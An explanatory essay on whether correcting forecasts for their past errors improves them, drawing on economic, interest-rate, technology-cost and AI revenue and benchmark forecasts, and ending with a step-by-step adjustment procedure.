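Oil price forecasts were too low during the boom of the 2000s and too high after it. Some AI forecasters similarly went from predicting too little progress to predicting too much after o3. Unlike oil prices, however, the best score on an unchanged benchmark cannot fall, so forecasts of it can become too high only if progress is slower than forecasters expect. Solar forecasts became too high in 2026, when installation fell short of what analysts had come to expect.

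## Does correcting for past errors make the next forecast better?

Correcting economic forecasts for their past errors has usually made them worse. The obvious remedy for a bias is to add the average past error to the next forecast:

corrected forecast = forecast + average past error

A forecaster who has been 5 points too low on average could add 5 points to the next forecast, but the average past error is only an estimate of the true bias. Suppose the true bias is b, and individual errors scatter around it with standard deviation s. An uncorrected bias adds b² to the mean squared error. Correcting with the average of n independent errors removes b² but adds s²/n, because the estimate is imprecise. The correction therefore helps only if the bias is larger than s/√n, the standard error of the average. If errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the forecaster has ten of them, the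 standard error is 0.63 points, so correcting a true bias of 0.5 points would increase the expected squared error.

That calculation also assumes that the bias stays the same, which is often false.

### A test on economic forecasts

Eva and Winkler tested this correction out of sample, meaning on data not used to estimate it. For each quarter after the first 40 in a series, they averaged the errors a forecaster could have seen by then, used that average to correct the consensus forecast for three quarters ahead, and compared the squared errors of the corrected and original forecasts. They repeated the exercise on 10,000 simulated histories with unpredictable errors to see how large a gain chance could produce.

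The macroeconomic forecasts below come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which began in 1968. The interest rate forecasts come from Blue Chip.

| Consensus forecast | Squared error after the correction |
|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP prices) | 42% larger |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | 7% larger |
| Real GDP | 4% larger |
| Unemployment rate | 3% larger |
| Industrial production | 1% smaller |
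| Gap between ten-year and two-year Treasury yields | 6% larger |
| The Fed's main interest rate | 6% smaller |
| Three-month Treasury yield | 13% smaller |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 30% smaller |
| Medium-grade corporate bond yield | 40% smaller |

The correction made forecasts worse for 11 of the 12 macroeconomic variables, and the gain on the twelfth, industrial production, was too small to distinguish from chance. It also failed for all three gaps between interest rates, but it worked for all eight interest rates themselves. It cut squared error on the ten-year yield by 30%, which shrinks the typical miss by about 16%.

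The large failure on GDP prices is probably due to the 1970s. Forecasters underestimated inflation in that decade, so a correction based on those errors would have raised forecasts just as inflation began to fall.

More elaborate corrections did little better. One moves each forecast further in the direction of its latest revision, on the theory that forecasters revise too little. When the pandemic hit in 2020, forecasters cut their predictions for economic growth, so this rule cut them further. Growth then rebounded faster than even the original forecasts implied. Averaging only the latest ten years of errors, to allow for a changing bias, did not help either, because a shorter record gives a noisier estimate.

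Hindsight makes corrections look better than they are. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Forecast Error Prediction* (Eva and Winkler, 2023), an earlier presentation with SPF data through 2021, tested a correction to ten-year yield forecasts that used both the average error and the latest revision. The correction would have cut squared error by 45% if the forecaster had known the whole record in advance, but by only about 12% with the information available at the time.

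### The interest rate exception after 2021

Eva and Winkler's data stop around 2022, just as interest rates were rising sharply. In January 2022, economists polled by the *Wall Street Journal* forecast a December ten-year yield that was 1.7 points too low. Subtracting half a point, roughly the average past error, would have increased the miss to 2.2 points.

That raises the squared error by about 1.95 squared points. When forecasts are too high by half a point on average, subtracting half a point reduces the squared error by only 0.25 per forecast on average, so one bad year cancels the gains from about eight ordinary ones. A forecaster who had made the correction since the 1990s would probably still have a lower total squared error than without it, but one who adopted it in 2015, after decades of evidence in its favor, would probably have a higher one.

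The correction would also have kept making forecasts worse after the surge, because one large miss barely changes an average taken over decades. CBO's early 2023 forecast of the ten-year rate was about 0.2 points too low. Subtracting its average past error of 0.4 points would have increased the miss to about 0.6 points.

Households' inflation forecasts followed the same pattern. From about 1990, the average American in the University of Michigan's survey expected more inflation than occurred. For two decades, subtracting the average error improved the forecast. After 2020, inflation rose much faster than households expected. In a newer household survey that began in 2013, where the inflation surge makes up more of the record, the correction increased squared errors by 10%.

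### Replacing judgment with a cost curve

For some technologies, forecasters can use a simple rule whose past errors researchers have already measured, instead of correcting a person's judgment. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making airplanes fell by a constant percentage each time total production doubled, a pattern now called Wright's law. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used this version of it:

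change in log cost = −ω × change in log cumulative production + u + 0.19 × last year's u

Here u is a random shock, and ω measures how fast costs fall as producers gain experience. The last term lets part of one year's shock carry over into the next. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, who developed the method, estimated ω at 0.38 for solar panels in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Each doubling of production therefore cuts the cost by 23% (2^−0.38 ≈ 0.77).

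The method also gives the size of the likely error. For long horizons, the expected squared error in log cost is approximately:

1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes in the data, and σ is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, which matters more for longer forecasts and shorter records.

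For solar panels, σ is 0.145 and m is 40. If production keeps growing at its past rate, costs should fall to about 30% of their starting level in ten years. The formula gives a typical error of 0.60 in log cost. Even with a 40-year record of steadily falling costs, the 95% range therefore runs from 9% of the starting level to 97%, which is almost no fall.

Lafond and colleagues tested the method by forecasting from past dates, using six years of data each time and looking up to 20 years ahead. According to Way and colleagues, this produced roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, and the errors at every horizon were about as large as the formula implied. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) had found much the same for a simpler rule, a generalized Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological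 Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best.

Its advantage over Moore's law is small, though. Production usually grows exponentially, so costs that fall with production also fall steadily over time, and the two rules make similar forecasts. Lafond and colleagues found that when one rule's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

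These tests make the method look better than it would in real use. Lafond and colleagues started with technologies whose costs had clearly improved over the whole record, which a forecaster cannot know in advance. Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs. The tests also used actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Energy agencies forecast solar production badly, and Wright's law would not have corrected that error.

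Correcting for past errors would have improved the cost forecasts made with the large energy models that inform climate policy. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from these models of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is the difference between a fall of 23% and one of 80%. Many of these models included Wright's law but also set a minimum cost for the technology, and actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

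### Cost curves against expert panels

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked cost-curve forecasts and predictions from expert panels for six energy technologies against actual 2019 costs. They made the cost-curve forecasts from the data available at various earlier dates.

The curves' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary that quotes the researchers, reports that the curves' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers warn against generalizing from so few technologies over at most ten years.

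Both methods nevertheless forecast costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think costs fell faster than the historical trend because policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. A rule fitted to the past can make one-sided errors too, when several related trends speed up together. This may be the closest parallel to AI, where progress on most benchmarks sped up at once.

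Cost curves also leave room for judgment. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible cost curves gave materially different projections even with the same rate of learning. For new technologies with little cost history, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) recommends asking experts how complex a design is and how much builders must customize it, features that they judge more reliably than they predict costs. The next step is to find how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen.

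### Simple rules in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar comparison on a wider mix of topics, using the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It scored participants on the 38 resolved questions against two rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual superforecasters and domain experts did not beat either rule.

The median of all participants' forecasts beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

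The mix of questions favored both rules. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and for those it is hard to beat a forecast of no change. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about the four AI questions, where scores moved fast and a no-change rule would have failed completely. The trend rule is the better standard for AI, and a forecaster who departs from it should be able to explain why.

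### Correcting an AI revenue forecast

AI companies' revenue is a good case for trying a correction because forecasters underestimated it by a lot. Revenue at the end of 2025 was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the $16 billion that AI Digest's median respondent had expected. The LEAP superforecasters expected $90 billion for the end of 2026, and multiplying that by the same factor gives $171 billion.

Other reasonable ways of using the same information give quite different answers:

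| Method | End of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast, uncorrected | $90 billion |
| Adding the 2025 miss in dollars | $104 billion |
| Multiplying by 1.4 | $126 billion |
| Repeating 2025's growth of about 4.8-fold | $144 billion |
| Multiplying by 1.9 | $171 billion |

Adding a dollar amount makes little sense for a quantity that grows by a large percentage each year. Multiplying by 1.4 makes more sense, because that factor is what remains of the 2025 miss after allowing for the survey's outdated starting figure. If the superforecasters had an accurate starting figure for 2026, only that part of the miss should carry over.

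The two forecasts also cover different companies. The 2025 figure included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while the $90 billion forecast excluded xAI. The correction also depends on the horizon. The 1.9-fold miss built up over about a year, so a forecast made halfway through 2026 would need a correction factor of only about √1.9, or 1.4.

The two companies' revenue reached $100 billion by July, already above the uncorrected forecast, so a correction upward was right. Revenue had grown from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, by about $10 billion, or 18%, a month. Another five months of the same dollar growth would bring it to about $150 billion, and another five months of the same percentage growth would bring it to about $234 billion. The corrected forecast of $171 billion lies between them. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion would require the percentage growth to continue almost unchanged.

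### Shifting the median or widening the range

Even if $171 billion turns out to be close, one earlier miss was a weak reason to nearly double a forecast. Some of that miss was bias and some was luck, and only the bias should recur. A standard remedy is to apply only part of the correction:

share to apply = B² / (B² + S²/n)

B is the typical size of a lasting bias, S is the typical size of one-off luck, and n is the number of independent misses. If, for illustration, B = 0.3 and S = 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, lasting biases are typically a factor of about 1.35 and one-off luck a factor of about 1.65. The table shows how the $90 billion forecast would then change if the average past miss was a factor of 1.9.

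| Independent misses | Share of the correction to apply | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | $107 billion |
| 2 | 42% | $118 billion |
| 4 | 59% | $131 billion |
| 10 | 78% | $149 billion |

A forecaster with different values of B and S would get different numbers, but a single miss should rarely justify the full correction. Misses on several questions that all depend on the same burst of progress count as roughly one miss.

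The alternative is to leave the median alone and widen the range around it. In the 2025 survey, only 58% of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the outcome. If errors follow a bell curve centered on the forecast, ranges that capture 58% of outcomes need to be about 1.6 times as wide to capture 80%. But everyone was forecasting the same outcome, so the 58% partly reflects one surprise. The survey's ranges for SWE-bench Verified needed no widening.

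Suppose a forecaster gives a range of $60 billion to $135 billion around the $90 billion median. Widening it 1.6 times on a logarithmic scale gives $47 billion to $172 billion. Multiplying the original range by 1.9 instead gives $114 billion to $257 billion, which excludes the original median because of one miss. Combining the same widening with a smaller upward shift, to a median of $107 billion, gives $56 billion to $204 billion.

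Whether to shift a forecast's median or widen its range depends on how consistent the past errors were. In the 2025 survey, the four benchmark forecasts scored in percentages were too low by about 6.6 points on average, but correcting each one by the average error on the other three would have increased the total squared error by 28%. The SWE-bench Verified forecast, already too high at 88%, would have risen to 99%. Because the errors ranged from 7 points too high to 20 points too low, they were a reason to widen the ranges and move the medians only a little. A larger shift makes sense when a panel has missed on the same side in several separate years.

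Corrections to benchmark scores should also use odds, because adding 20 points to a forecast of 90% gives an impossible score of 110%. On Cybench, the forecast was 62% and the outcome 82%, so the odds of a correct answer were 2.8 times what forecasters expected. Applying that factor to a forecast of 90% gives 96%.

### Weighting forecasters by their record

An analyst could give more weight to people who have been accurate before, instead of adjusting everyone's forecast. In the 2022 tournament, weighting groups this way would have helped little, because the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Participants' short-run accuracy was also unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks, so it gave no guidance about whose long-term views to trust.

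Past records may be more useful when they cover the same kind of question, as with the domain experts' better record on the tournament's AI questions. But groups learn, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP had caught up with the experts. Giving them less weight because of their 2022 results would have corrected for a difference that had disappeared. An individual's record can also mislead. Cotra's strong result in the 2025 survey was a poor guide to the accuracy of the time horizon forecast that followed.

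Moving individual forecasts toward the consensus has worked better. Eva and Winkler found that economists whose past forecasts were above the average tended to be too high again, and those below it too low. Correcting each person's forecast for their past distance from the consensus reduced squared errors for every variable tested, by 3% for consumer price inflation, 6% for real GDP and 7% for the ten-year yield. The gains built up steadily over the years. This correction does not reduce errors that the whole panel shares.

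### When the trend ends

Correcting for a shared error is riskiest late in a run of misses in the same direction. Each new miss makes the bias look more certain, so the correction is close to full size when the run ends. Solar forecasts were mostly too low for nearly two decades, but BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast for 2026 was too high, and any upward correction would have made it worse.

Forecasters may also have already raised their forecasts after reading about their earlier underestimates, and an analyst who then applies the old correction factor corrects the same error twice. After OpenAI announced o3, for example, AI Digest's respondents forecast FrontierMath scores that were too high, so raising their forecasts would have made them less accurate.

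### A procedure for adjusting an AI forecast

1. Check the starting figure and the date of the forecast. If the figure was outdated, apply the forecaster's expected growth to the right one before doing anything else.
2. Calculate what the recent trend implies, using percentage growth for revenue and time horizons and odds for benchmark scores. If the forecast is far from the trend, look for the forecaster's reason.
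3. Collect every scored forecast by the same panel, or a similar one, for the same kind of quantity at a similar horizon. Include the ones that were too high, and count misses with a common cause as one.
4. If the errors lean to one side, shift the median by part of the average error. A quarter is a reasonable start after one miss, and more than half needs several independent ones. Shift less if the panel has already responded to its earlier errors.
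5. Widen the range if past ranges missed too often, and keep the lower end low enough to include a return to slower progress.
6. Write down both the original and the adjusted forecast, and score both when the date arrives. If the adjusted forecasts do worse, stop adjusting.
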